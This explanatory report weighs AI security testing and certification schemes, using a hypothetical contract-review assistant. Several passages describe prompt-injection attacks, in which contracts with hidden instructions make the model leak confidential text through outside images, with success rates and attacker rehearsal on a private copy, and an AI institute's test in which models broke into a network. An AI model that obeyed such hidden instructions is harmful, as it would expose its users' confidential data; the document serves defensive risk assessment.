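The second finding is harder to rate. Six leaks in 300 trials is a rate of 2%. With five hostile contracts a year, as the firm assumed in its risk assessment, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10%. On the firm's scale, that is a likelihood of 3 and, with an impact of 3, a score of 9. However, all six leaks came from the same contract, which worked in six of its ten runs. An attacker who found that wording would use it every time:

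```
Average attack:  1 − (1 − 0.02)^5 ≈ 0.10
Best attack:     1 − (1 − 0.60)^5 ≈ 0.99
```

The likelihood then scores 5 and the risk scores 15. The testers should rate the weakness by the best attack they found, because an attacker need not use an average one. The 60% is a rough figure, since six successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%.

The firm could forbid outside images in the system prompt. This would probably make the leak rarer, but the testers would need many more trials to measure by how much. The firm instead adds code that removes outside images from every answer, because this works whatever the model writes.

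The testers return for a retest after the firm has made its changes. They run 300 tests with the contract that worked before. Ten would prove little, since an attack that succeeds 26% of the time would still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. They also write new variations, in case the fix blocks only the form of image address they used before, and rerun the harmless contracts to check that the assistant still works. The fix for document numbers needs only one test on each function that opens a document, because ordinary code gives the same response each time.

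The testers' final report lists the dates, the model and prompt versions, the attacks they tried and the parts they did not test. A customer who receives only a one-page letter confirming that a penetration test took place cannot tell whether they attacked the assistant.

### What a number of failed attacks can prove

An attack that rarely works can still be dangerous if the attacker can repeat it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For an attack that works 1% of the time:

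```
1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63
```

An attacker therefore has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, 95% in 300, and over 99% in 500.

Testers have the reverse problem of estimating how high the true success rate, p, could be when all n attempts have failed. They can use the method from the firm's risk assessment and solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p, which gives the upper limit at 95% confidence. This limit is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

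| Independent trials without a success | True rate could still be as high as | An attacker's chance in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

Even 300 trials without a successful attack do not rule out an attack that would probably succeed within 100 attempts. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with 100 attempts has less than a 5% chance of success, testers would need about 5,800 trials without a successful attack.

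Those figures also assume that the trials are independent. The firm's trials were not, because the testers ran 30 contracts ten times each. If a contract that fails once almost always fails again, nine of its ten runs add little information. In the extreme case, 300 clean runs would count as only 30 trials, and the upper limit would be 9.5% instead of 1%. Repeating a contract shows how reliably that contract works, but testers need more contracts, and more varied ones, to learn about hostile contracts in general.

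A real attacker breaks the assumption more seriously by learning from each failure. If the first attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure raises the next attempt's chance by 0.1 percentage points, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is about 83%. It would be 39% if the attempts were independent and each had a 1% chance.

The firm may never see those failures. It sells the assistant to anyone who pays, so the other party to a negotiation could open an account, try drafts on its own copy until one worked, and then send that draft to the real target. Rate limits and alerts on the victim's account can catch repeated attacks, but they would not help here because the victim's logs would show a single attempt.

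Trial counts are still useful for comparing two versions of the firm's assistant, and they give a fair idea of how well it resists someone who copies a known attack from the internet. The firm learns more about its resistance to a determined opponent by paying skilled testers to keep revising their attacks and asking how many hours they needed for their first success, although a different team might have been quicker.

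A result also applies only to the system that the testers attacked, and the supplier can change part of that system overnight. Peters-Gill and colleagues compared five models and found that resistance to the same attacks varied widely, so changing the model alone can invalidate a test result. The firm cannot assume that every update will be an improvement.

After each update, the firm needs to repeat the tests of the model's behaviour, such as how often hidden text distorts a summary. It doesn't have to retest the server's check on document ownership or the code that removes images, because neither depends on the model. A new set of 300 independent trials of the model's behaviour would have a 95% chance of catching a weakness with a success rate of 1%, but only a 26% chance if the rate were 0.1%.

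### The UK market for AI security testing

The firm would be buying in a young market. DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) includes a survey of 50 companies that sell AI security services, almost half of the 111 that a parallel study had counted in the UK. Pye Tait Consulting carried out the research, interviewing the companies between November 2025 and January 2026, and DSIT published the results in July.

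Respondents mentioned penetration testing more often than any other service, and it was common at every stage of an AI system's life. It often included red teaming of the model. Smaller companies typically offered only one or two AI services, usually including penetration testing. For other services, many respondents described their own methods, and DSIT found much less agreement on how to secure AI than on how to secure ordinary software.

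The survey asked how far each company's services helped customers to meet the principles of the UK's AI code and EN 304 223, without naming either document at that point. Coverage was best for design and development, and weaker later on:

| Help for customers with | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Evaluating threats and managing risks | 78% had a service mainly for this |
| Testing and evaluation | 77% had a service mainly for this |
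| Securing infrastructure | 72% had a service mainly for this |
| Security updates and mitigations | 16% offered nothing |
| Communicating with users | 16% offered nothing |
| Disposing of data and models | 27% offered nothing |

The contract-review firm could therefore find someone to attack its assistant more easily than someone to confirm that it had deleted a former customer's contracts. Most companies offer some help with disposal, but no specific service for deployment, maintenance or disposal appeared more than a few times.

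Of the respondents, 92% knew of the code and 86% knew of the standard, though fewer than half knew either in detail. Only 16% referred to the code when dealing with clients, and 14% to the standard. Respondents who knew the documents rated how much the documents would influence their products on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rating was about 6, and the most common was 5.

Respondents estimated that 35% of their AI security services cost customers nothing and 37% cost £50,000 or more a year. Only 7% of ordinary software security services cost that much. DSIT concludes that this price range makes cost less likely to be a significant barrier for small organisations. That seems optimistic, because some providers were still at the proof-of-concept stage, which may explain some of the free services, and £50,000 could be a 60-person firm's entire annual security budget.

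The awareness figures may be too high. DSIT advertised the survey in its own cyber security newsletter, whose readers are more likely to know about DSIT's code. Respondents also knew the government had commissioned the research, which gave them a reason to present themselves well. The sample was small and not statistically representative, and 15 of the 50 companies had at least 250 employees.

The coverage figures have a different weakness. Respondents judged their services against one-line summaries of the principles, not the detailed provisions. They also reported which services they sell, and nobody checked how well they perform them. A company that runs ten well-known injections and one that spends two weeks devising new ones could both report offering AI penetration testing.

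### Certification that deals with AI directly

Test reports are detailed, but customers find it hard to compare one supplier's with another's. Certificates for AI security would be easier to compare if every holder had passed the same assessment. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* lists products, services, processes, management systems, organisations and persons as things that can be assessed. Most available or planned schemes examine an organisation or its processes, even when they deal specifically with AI.

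| Scheme or specification | Status | What the assessor examines | Who assesses | What may remain untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI TS 104 216 | In production as of June 2026 | Conformity with EN 304 223 | Not yet clear | Attacks that the developer did not think of |
| ETSI TS 104 008 | Published in January 2026 | Continuous measurements of an AI system | The organisation itself, an outside auditor or a certification body | Anything that nobody has chosen to measure |
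| Singapore's Cyber Essentials and Cyber Trust marks | Extended to AI in April 2025 | An organisation's security, including its use of AI | Certification bodies appointed by the government | How the organisation's AI product responds to attack |
| Scheme for the UK Software Security Code | Planned | How a vendor builds and maintains software | Independent assessors, once the scheme exists | How the model behaves |
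| ISO/IEC 42001 | Available since December 2023 | How an organisation manages AI | Certification bodies | The security of the product |

#### Conformity with EN 304 223

TS 104 216, the companion specification to EN 304 223, would come closest to a certificate for the contract assistant. Hall, a DSIT official, describes the standard's requirements as "clear, testable" in the post *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI* and expects conformity assessment to help more organisations adopt the standard.

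The latest firm evidence of its status is the minister's June 2026 answer that it was still in production. ETSI's *TC SAI* web page shows four documents from its committee for AI security. This document is not among them, but the page also omits others that the committee has published.

Much depends on how the drafters treat the standard's loosely worded requirement to carry out security tests. If assessors only have to confirm that a Developer tested its system, a weak test will be enough. If they have to run attacks themselves, the assessment will reveal more, but it will cost more and the set of attacks will need constant updating. Even after publication, certification bodies would have to offer the assessment and train people to carry it out before they could issue certificates.

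#### Continuous assessment

ETSI (2026) argues that audits at a single point in time are "no longer sufficient" for AI systems. Its alternative, TS 104 008, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), describes a process in which software collects evidence about a system throughout its life and updates its conformity status.

The organisation first chooses the standards, laws or other requirements the system must meet. It then identifies the risks, turns each requirement into something measurable, and sets up the measurements. ETSI's two worked examples are a support-ticket assistant that might leak personal information and a demand-forecasting system whose input data may gradually change.

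The contract-review firm could run 50 hostile contracts every night and count how many made the system try to send confidential text outside the firm. If an update gave hidden instructions a 1% success rate and the trials were independent, one night's tests would have a 39% chance of detecting the change, and six nights' tests would have a 95% chance. The firm would probably learn of the problem within a week instead of at its next yearly audit.

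A claim to follow TS 104 008 does not mean that an outsider was involved, because the process can end in a self-assessment, an assessment by an outside party or certification. The specification covers quality, safety, transparency and governance as well as security, so a system could have a perfect record on measurements that do not include prompt injection. If the firm tested the assistant on the same 50 contracts every night, its programmers might end up improving its performance only on those 50. An outside auditor could reduce this problem by regularly replacing some of the contracts.

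#### Singapore's two marks

In April 2025, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) extended its two certification marks, Cyber Essentials and Cyber Trust, to cover AI, cloud services and industrial systems. According to CSA's *Cybersecurity Certification for Organisations*, Cyber Essentials is for small organisations that need basic measures, and Cyber Trust is for larger ones that take a risk-based approach.

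The extended Cyber Essentials includes guidance on tracking AI tools that employees bring to work. Applicants to the UK scheme of the same name answer no questions about these tools. Cyber Trust goes further, because its list of risk scenarios includes an attacker using malicious prompts to manipulate a language model the organisation uses. A firm that had never thought of prompt injection would come across it during a Cyber Trust assessment, which is not guaranteed under ISO/IEC 27001.

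However, both marks certify organisations, not products. Considering a scenario and recording a response is a risk assessment, and the response could be inadequate. If the contract-review firm opened an office in Singapore and earned the Cyber Trust mark, its customers would know that it had considered prompt injection, but not whether a hostile contract could still make the assistant reveal a price.

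#### The planned scheme for secure software

The UK's voluntary *Software Security Code of Practice*, published by DSIT, applies to the firm's own code, which Cyber Essentials leaves out. Its 14 principles cover secure development, protection of the systems that build the software, maintenance, and communication with customers. Following it would require the firm, for instance, to control and log changes to those build systems.

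A vendor can already assess itself against the code. The government has broken the principles down into specific claims, such as what a vendor following each one should be able to show. Crowell & Moring's *AI and Cybersecurity Under the Spotlight* (2025) describes a form that vendors can complete and give to customers. Taylor Wessing's *UK government publishes software security code of practice for software vendors* (2025) adds that customers can demand an independent audit instead. Both law firms reported in May 2025 that the government was developing a certification scheme based on this process.

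There is little sign that the certification scheme has started. In January 2026 the UK government launched the *Software Security Ambassadors scheme*, but ambassadors promote the code and do not certify anyone. When Pye Tait interviewed software security companies that winter, one suggestion for increasing demand was to introduce certification. The government that announced the plan has since left office.

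Even a working scheme would be about how the firm writes software. An assessor might well find the missing check on document ownership, or at least find that the firm had no process to catch it. But the code applies to software in general, so an assessor would have no particular reason to examine what the model does with hidden text.

#### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for AI management systems with the same basic structure as ISO/IEC 27001. An organisation identifies the risks of its AI, assesses how its systems could affect people and society, chooses controls and reviews whether they work. The 38 reference controls cover subjects such as data quality, system documentation and the information users receive. A certification body audits the organisation and issues the certificate, as it does for information security.

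The standard covers fairness, safety and transparency as well as security. An auditor would ask the contract-review firm how it decided the assistant was ready for release and might ask to see test results, but would not attack the assistant. The certificate is useful evidence that someone at the firm is responsible for what the AI does. Customers should not treat it as a security test, and a firm with all three certificates could still have every weakness the outside testers found.

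#### Tests of the product by certification bodies

Certification bodies are also beginning to assess AI products. In October 2026, BSI launched schemes for high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models and the management of product risks (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). Good performance does not make an assistant secure, because it can summarise ordinary contracts accurately and still follow instructions hidden in a hostile one. Before paying for such an assessment, the contract-review firm should ask whether the assessors will try to attack the assistant, whether they will test it with its email tool connected, and what happens to the result when the supplier changes the model.

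## How buyers use the certificates and what effect they have on security

Buyers can rarely get a certificate that covers an AI product itself, so many ask their suppliers for Cyber Essentials or ISO/IEC 27001 certification instead. Procurement rules require some public bodies to ask for it.

### Public contracts

Since 2014, suppliers bidding for certain UK public contracts have had to hold Cyber Essentials or Cyber Essentials Plus, or show that they have equivalent controls. The current rules are in the UK government's *Cyber Essentials Scheme* (2025), a procurement policy note known as PPN 014. They bind central government departments, their agencies and NHS bodies, which must ask for this evidence when a contract involves any of the following:

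- personal information about citizens, such as home addresses or bank details
- personal information about government employees, ministers or special advisers
- IT systems designed to store or process data classified as OFFICIAL, the lowest government classification
- information about the day-to-day business of government, public services or public finances

If a department used the contract-review assistant on its own supplier agreements, the last category would probably apply, because it includes commercial information that companies provided in confidence. The firm would normally have to show its certificate before the department awarded the contract, and renew it every year.

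The rules recommend Cyber Essentials Plus where the risk of cyber attack is higher, but set no threshold. Procurement teams at CCS, the government's central purchasing body, choose the level based on the nature of the contract and the type of market. Buyers must not demand certificates for every contract, because that could deter small firms from bidding.

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate does not meet the requirement by itself because, according to the UK government, organisations implementing the standard do not usually include all five Cyber Essentials controls, and auditors are unlikely to test them. A supplier may offer other evidence. For Cyber Essentials Plus, the UK government's *Updates to the Cyber Essentials Scheme* (2023), the previous version of the note, required a competent and independent third party to verify the controls in every case.

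The rules also set out two limits that matter for AI. Cyber Essentials "does not assure specific products or services being supplied", so a buyer who needs assurance about the product has to apply another standard. The certificate also might not cover third parties that receive the buyer's information from the supplier. The contract-review firm sends the text of the contracts to its model supplier, so the department would have to decide separately whether to ask the model supplier for a certificate.

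The NHS has asked for evidence about the product as well. The 2021 version of its *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria*, which covers digital health products including those that use AI, required a Cyber Essentials certificate and a summary of an external penetration test from the previous 12 months. The test had to cover a standard list of web application flaws. NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI tools that write notes of medical consultations tells health organisations to check products against these criteria. However, a tester could cover the whole list without checking how such a tool responds when somebody in the room dictates instructions to it.

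### Private supply chains

The UK government wants large companies to make similar demands. Those that sign its *Government Cyber Resilience Pledge* (2026) promise to make cyber security a board responsibility, join a free NCSC warning service, and audit which of their suppliers hold Cyber Essentials. DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026) put the number of signatories at over 230 in November.

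The pledge commits signatories to a "risk-based approach" to requiring Cyber Essentials from suppliers, and they may exempt a supplier if the board is satisfied with other assurance. This is looser than the obligation to demand Cyber Essentials throughout the supply chain that Muncaster (2026) describes in *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low*. Signatories do not have to be certified themselves, and the UK government has no formal way to check that they keep their promises. It also tells them that Cyber Essentials alone will not give enough assurance about many suppliers. A large law firm that signed the pledge could therefore ask the contract-review firm for both its certificate and a report from testers who had attacked the assistant.

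In its supply-chain playbook, the NCSC advises buyers to group their suppliers by risk and set a minimum requirement for each group. It has found that promoting Cyber Essentials to suppliers has limited impact on its own, and that buyers who want significant improvements need to require it. It suggests that contracts include a right to audit and a penalty if a certificate lapses. When buyers group AI suppliers, they should consider what the product can do, such as sending email, as well as what data it holds.

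Sometimes a buyer fails its own Cyber Essentials assessment because of technology that another company manages for it. KBY Technologies' *Cyber Essentials Compatible Managed Service* describes a badge that the NCSC and IASME announced on 2 December 2026 to address this problem. To earn it, an IT provider must hold Cyber Essentials Plus and pass a verified self-assessment and an observational audit of one named service. The badge does not certify the provider's other services or its customers. IASME and the NCSC tested the scheme with 28 providers early in 2026, and buyers should be able to use it later in December.

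The badge applies to a particular service, so it is more specific than a certificate for a whole company, but the auditor still checks the five Cyber Essentials controls. If an IT provider added an AI support agent to a badged service, the badge would give customers no reason to think anyone had tested whether the agent could be manipulated.

### The EU AI Act

Neither certificate counts as proof of conformity with Article 15 of the EU AI Act. That article requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and covers attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model produce errors.

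The Act gives providers two ways to gain a legal presumption that they meet the cybersecurity requirement. They can follow a harmonised standard, which a European standards body drafts at the Commission's request and the Commission then lists in the EU's Official Journal, or they can certify the system under an EU cybersecurity scheme that the Commission has also listed there. ISO/IEC 27001 certification covers an organisation's management system, and Cyber Essentials is a UK scheme, so neither gives this presumption. EN 304 223 is a European Standard, but that alone does not make it a harmonised standard.

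An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can still save a provider some work. The provider's risk assessments, supplier checks and test records may help to show what it did about the attacks in Article 15, but it would need evidence about the AI system as well as the office network.

Providers also have more time than the original Act allowed. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Reviewing commercial contracts is probably not a high-risk use, but Article 15 would apply if the firm adapted its assistant to rank job applicants for customers in the EU.

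### How many businesses are certified

Official figures in DSIT's newsletter show a record 61,430 Cyber Essentials certificates in the year to 30 June 2026, which Muncaster reports as a 20% increase. The total counts some organisations twice, because everyone who earns Plus must first earn a basic certificate. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) therefore uses the 46,245 basic certificates as its total. Of these, 15,185 (32.8%) also led to a Plus certificate.

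CyberSmart estimates that 3.26% of UK businesses with employees hold a certificate, up from 2.72% a year earlier. The share depends heavily on size.

| Employees | Cyber Essentials at either level | Cyber Essentials Plus |
|---|---|---|
| 250 or more | 51.6% | 25.8% |
| 50 to 249 | 23.8% | 9.6% |
| 10 to 49 | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| Under 10 | 1.4% | 0.4% |

With 60 staff and a Plus certificate, the contract-review firm would be in a minority of about one in ten medium-sized businesses. The true shares are probably a little lower, because one organisation can hold several certificates and CyberSmart divides all certificates, presumably including those of charities and public bodies, by the number of private businesses alone.

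Over the four quarters to June 2026, about 12% of applicants said they needed the certificate for a commercial contract and 11% for a government one. Another 40% wanted to give their customers confidence, which may also reflect pressure from buyers. Muncaster reports that, according to the government, no organisation had sought a certificate in the past year because a customer had asked for one, but that is almost certainly misleading. CyberSmart found that the answer "required by a customer" dropped to zero in 2024, probably because the form changed.

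Low awareness limits uptake of the scheme. ITPro's *What businesses need to know about the update to Cyber Essentials* (2026) cites a government survey in which only 12% of businesses knew of it. In November, the government cut the price by 75% for businesses with fewer than 250 employees, which now pay between £80 and £125 plus VAT, according to DCMS. Companies that have signed the pledge can also refer groups of small suppliers for free certification. Those prices are for the basic level, so the contract-review firm would still have to pay an assessor to test its laptops and servers.

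### Whether certified firms suffer fewer attacks

Officials most often quote the statistic that certified organisations are 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance. ITPro attributes it to the minister Liz Lloyd, in January 2026, and Muncaster repeats it as a government claim. Neither explains who made the comparison, how many firms it covered or whether the two groups were alike.

The last point matters most, because careful firms may be more likely to seek a certificate. Suppose that careful firms have a 1% chance of making a claim each year and careless firms have a 10% chance, whether or not they are certified. If 95% of certified firms are careful, compared with 20% of the others, the claim rates would be:

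```
Certified:    0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%
Uncertified:  0.20 × 1% + 0.80 × 10% = 8.2%
```

In this example, which uses invented proportions, certified firms would make 82% fewer claims even though the certificate had no effect. It shows how much of the gap self-selection could explain.

Differences in insurance could also distort the comparison. UK organisations with a turnover under £20 million that certify their whole business get £25,000 of cover included, according to the NCSC. Some may forget they have it or suffer losses it does not cover. Firms that buy a policy separately may do so because they expect to need it. A fair study would compare firms of the same size and industry, with the same policy, before and after some of them were certified.

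St James's Place, a large pensions and life company, provides better evidence for the scheme. It asked more than 2,800 independent businesses in its partner network to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus, and its head of cyber security reported about 80% fewer incidents. Self-selection is less of a concern here because the company asked the whole network to certify. However, this is the company's own account and has no comparison group. Incidents might have fallen for other reasons, such as a new email filter, or partners might have reported fewer of them. In its pledge document, the UK government generalises the result to "up to an 80% reduction" at "some organisations".

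In *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (2015), Such and colleagues at Lancaster University avoided self-selection by studying the controls instead of the firms that choose them. They took 200 known vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet and worked out what would happen on small companies' networks with and without the Cyber Essentials controls. The controls mitigated nearly all of the vulnerabilities, some only partly.

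This is good evidence that the controls work against the attacks they were meant to stop, if a firm applies them properly. It does not show how many certified firms do so throughout the year. The choice of known vulnerabilities also favours the scheme, because most of them have a vendor's update and one of the five controls is to install updates. Such and colleagues did their work years before companies connected language models to email, so their sample would not have included attacks like an instruction hidden in a contract.

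The government's own *Cyber Essentials Impact Evaluation* (2024) relied mainly on what users of the scheme reported. About four in five were confident that the controls protected them against common attacks. People who have paid and worked for a certificate are likely to think well of it, and they cannot know how many attacks they would have suffered without it. The survey is more useful as evidence that firms understood their risks better after certification. It did not test AI products.

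The basic certificate costs so little that even weak evidence that it works may be enough to justify buying it. The government puts the average cost of a significant cyber attack on a business at almost £195,000. A firm that pays £125 would recover the fee if certification lowered its yearly chance of such an attack by 0.064 percentage points. Staff time would raise the cost, perhaps to several thousand pounds, but the firm would still need a reduction of only a few percentage points.

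### Studies of ISO/IEC 27001

Research on ISO/IEC 27001 has tended to measure financial results, which listed companies publish, rather than breaches, which they often do not disclose. *The Impact of ISO 27001 Certification on Firm Performance* (Hsu, Wang and Lu, 2016) compared certified companies with similar uncertified ones and found no significant improvement in financial performance. *Information security and value creation* (Podrecca and colleagues, 2022) studied US-listed companies and found that certified firms went on to do better on measures such as profitability.

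Both studies matched companies to reduce the effect of self-selection, but companies of the same size and in the same industry can still differ in other ways. A company might seek certification because it is about to expand into a market where customers demand it, and the expansion could raise its profits. Even if certification does bring a financial benefit, that benefit might come from winning more contracts rather than from better security.

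Measuring the effect of certification on breaches would be difficult. A company with good monitoring discovers more break-ins than one with none, so certification could increase the number of reported incidents while reducing the harm. Management systems also vary, so an average across certified companies would combine firms that tested their AI products thoroughly with firms that never listed AI as a risk. Neither of these studies examined AI systems, so customers have no measured success rate for the standard in this area.

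### The Salesloft Drift thefts

A theft in August 2025 shows how an AI product can expose data at a certified company without anyone manipulating the model. Drift is an AI chat product that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its seller, Salesloft, acquired it in 2024. Many companies had connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts, where they keep customer records. For each connection, Drift held an OAuth token, a secret that lets one program use another without a person signing in.

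An attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where the company kept source code, between March and June, according to Salesloft's summary of an investigation by the security company Mandiant. The attacker then reached Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025), Google's threat intelligence team described how the attacker used the tokens to copy records from Salesforce and searched those records for passwords and access keys. Google estimated that the theft could have affected more than 700 organisations.

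The Salesloft Drift breach affected Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that has held an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate since 2019. In *The impact of the Salesloft Drift breach on Cloudflare and our customers* (2025), Cloudflare disclosed that the attacker had copied the text of customers' support cases. It found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text, saw no sign that they had been misused, and replaced them all.

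Cloudflare's certificate was evidence that it had a working process for managing security risks, including those from suppliers. The certificate did not cover Salesloft's systems, where the attack began. The theft does not prove that Cloudflare broke the standard, because a firm can assess a supplier properly and still be harmed when that supplier is attacked. Cloudflare's quick replacement of the tokens is the kind of response a management system should produce.

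The Cyber Essentials controls might have helped at the first step if the attacker got into GitHub through an account without MFA, but Salesloft did not explain in its summary how the attacker got in. MFA could not have helped at the last step, because a stolen token works without a login. A customer relying on a Salesloft certificate would have needed to check that its scope included Drift, because a company's existing certificate does not automatically cover a product it has just bought.

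EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw described earlier, exploited the model's behaviour, whereas the Drift attacker did not need to message the chatbot at all. The contract-review firm has to guard against both kinds of attack. Its email login is its nearest equivalent to a Drift token, which is another reason to limit that login to sending email.

### Attackers who use AI

Cyber Essentials assumes an attacker with limited skill. The UK government describes the Plus tests as a check against basic attacks that use "commodity tools that are widely available online". If a capable AI model became one of those tools, that description would cover much stronger attacks.

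The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that both OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had hardened the network and not planted a way in, and both models did original security research to break it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded, and no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

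The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A criminal would have to get around the safeguards and obtain that access themselves. Firewalls, MFA and prompt updates could make the access harder to obtain, and staff who watched for alerts might interrupt an attack. The institute did not test the five Cyber Essentials controls, so its result cannot show how often attackers would break into a certified company.

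It does weaken the assumption that only a patient expert would study one firm's systems. At $168 an attempt, an attacker could try 100 companies for $16,800, although attacks on real networks might cost more. This matters particularly for the contract-review firm's own code, which Cyber Essentials does not cover. A model that can do original security research could plausibly search hundreds of small software companies for mistakes like the firm's missing check on document ownership, when none of those companies would previously have been worth a skilled attacker's time.

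### Whether 14 days is too long

In October 2026, emergency fixes for PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, showed how quickly attacks can follow an update. The fixes, released on 21 October, were for two critical flaws that researchers had reported after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. News of the flaws leaked early. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*.

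SC Media UK reported in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* that attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers by 26 October. Cyber Essentials gave firms until 4 November to install the fixes. If certified firms had installed them at an even rate over the 14 days, about 64% (9/14) would still have been vulnerable on 26 October, the fifth day, while complying with the rule.

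The argument for shortening the 14-day limit on installing updates is that attackers can compare the old code with the new, find the flaw that was fixed and write an attack against anyone who has not updated. This used to take time and skill, and an AI model that can do the work reduces both. The limit has not changed in response. Heaton (2026) points out in *Two answers now fail Cyber Essentials outright* that the 14-day rule is years old, although ITPro called the April 2026 update to Cyber Essentials a reduction in the patching window.

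Defenders of the present rule can point out that nobody had reported mass exploitation of the PHP flaws by 26 October. The NCSC's *Why ‘building strong foundations’ has never mattered more* (2026), part of its 2026 annual review, maintains that applying the fundamentals is still the best way to repel many commodity attacks. The Lancaster results support that view for known vulnerabilities. A very short limit could also cause harm, since an untested update might break a hospital's booking system or a small firm's only product. The 14-day limit is also a maximum, and Cyber Essentials already requires automatic updates where possible, so many machines should receive a fix much sooner.

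These replies are good reasons to keep the five controls, but weaker reasons to allow 14 days for updates on every machine. A server that anyone on the internet can reach is far more exposed than a laptop behind a firewall, and the contract-review firm has only four servers. Requiring critical flaws on servers like these to be fixed within two or three days would remove much of the danger without rushing updates on 60 laptops.

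A firm that cannot test an update that quickly could disable the vulnerable feature or take the service offline for a day. Ian Glennon of the security company Qualys told ITPro that such mitigations count as fixes under Cyber Essentials. The firm should check this with its assessor before relying on it.

A shorter limit would not help against a flaw that an attacker finds first using a model, because there would be no update to install. The damage would then depend on how much an intruder could reach from one server and how soon somebody noticed. To deal with both problems, the firm can use its ISO/IEC 27001 management system to set its own two-day limit for updating the servers, restrict what each server can access, and name who responds to alerts at night. An auditor could then hold the firm to that limit, even though Cyber Essentials allows longer.
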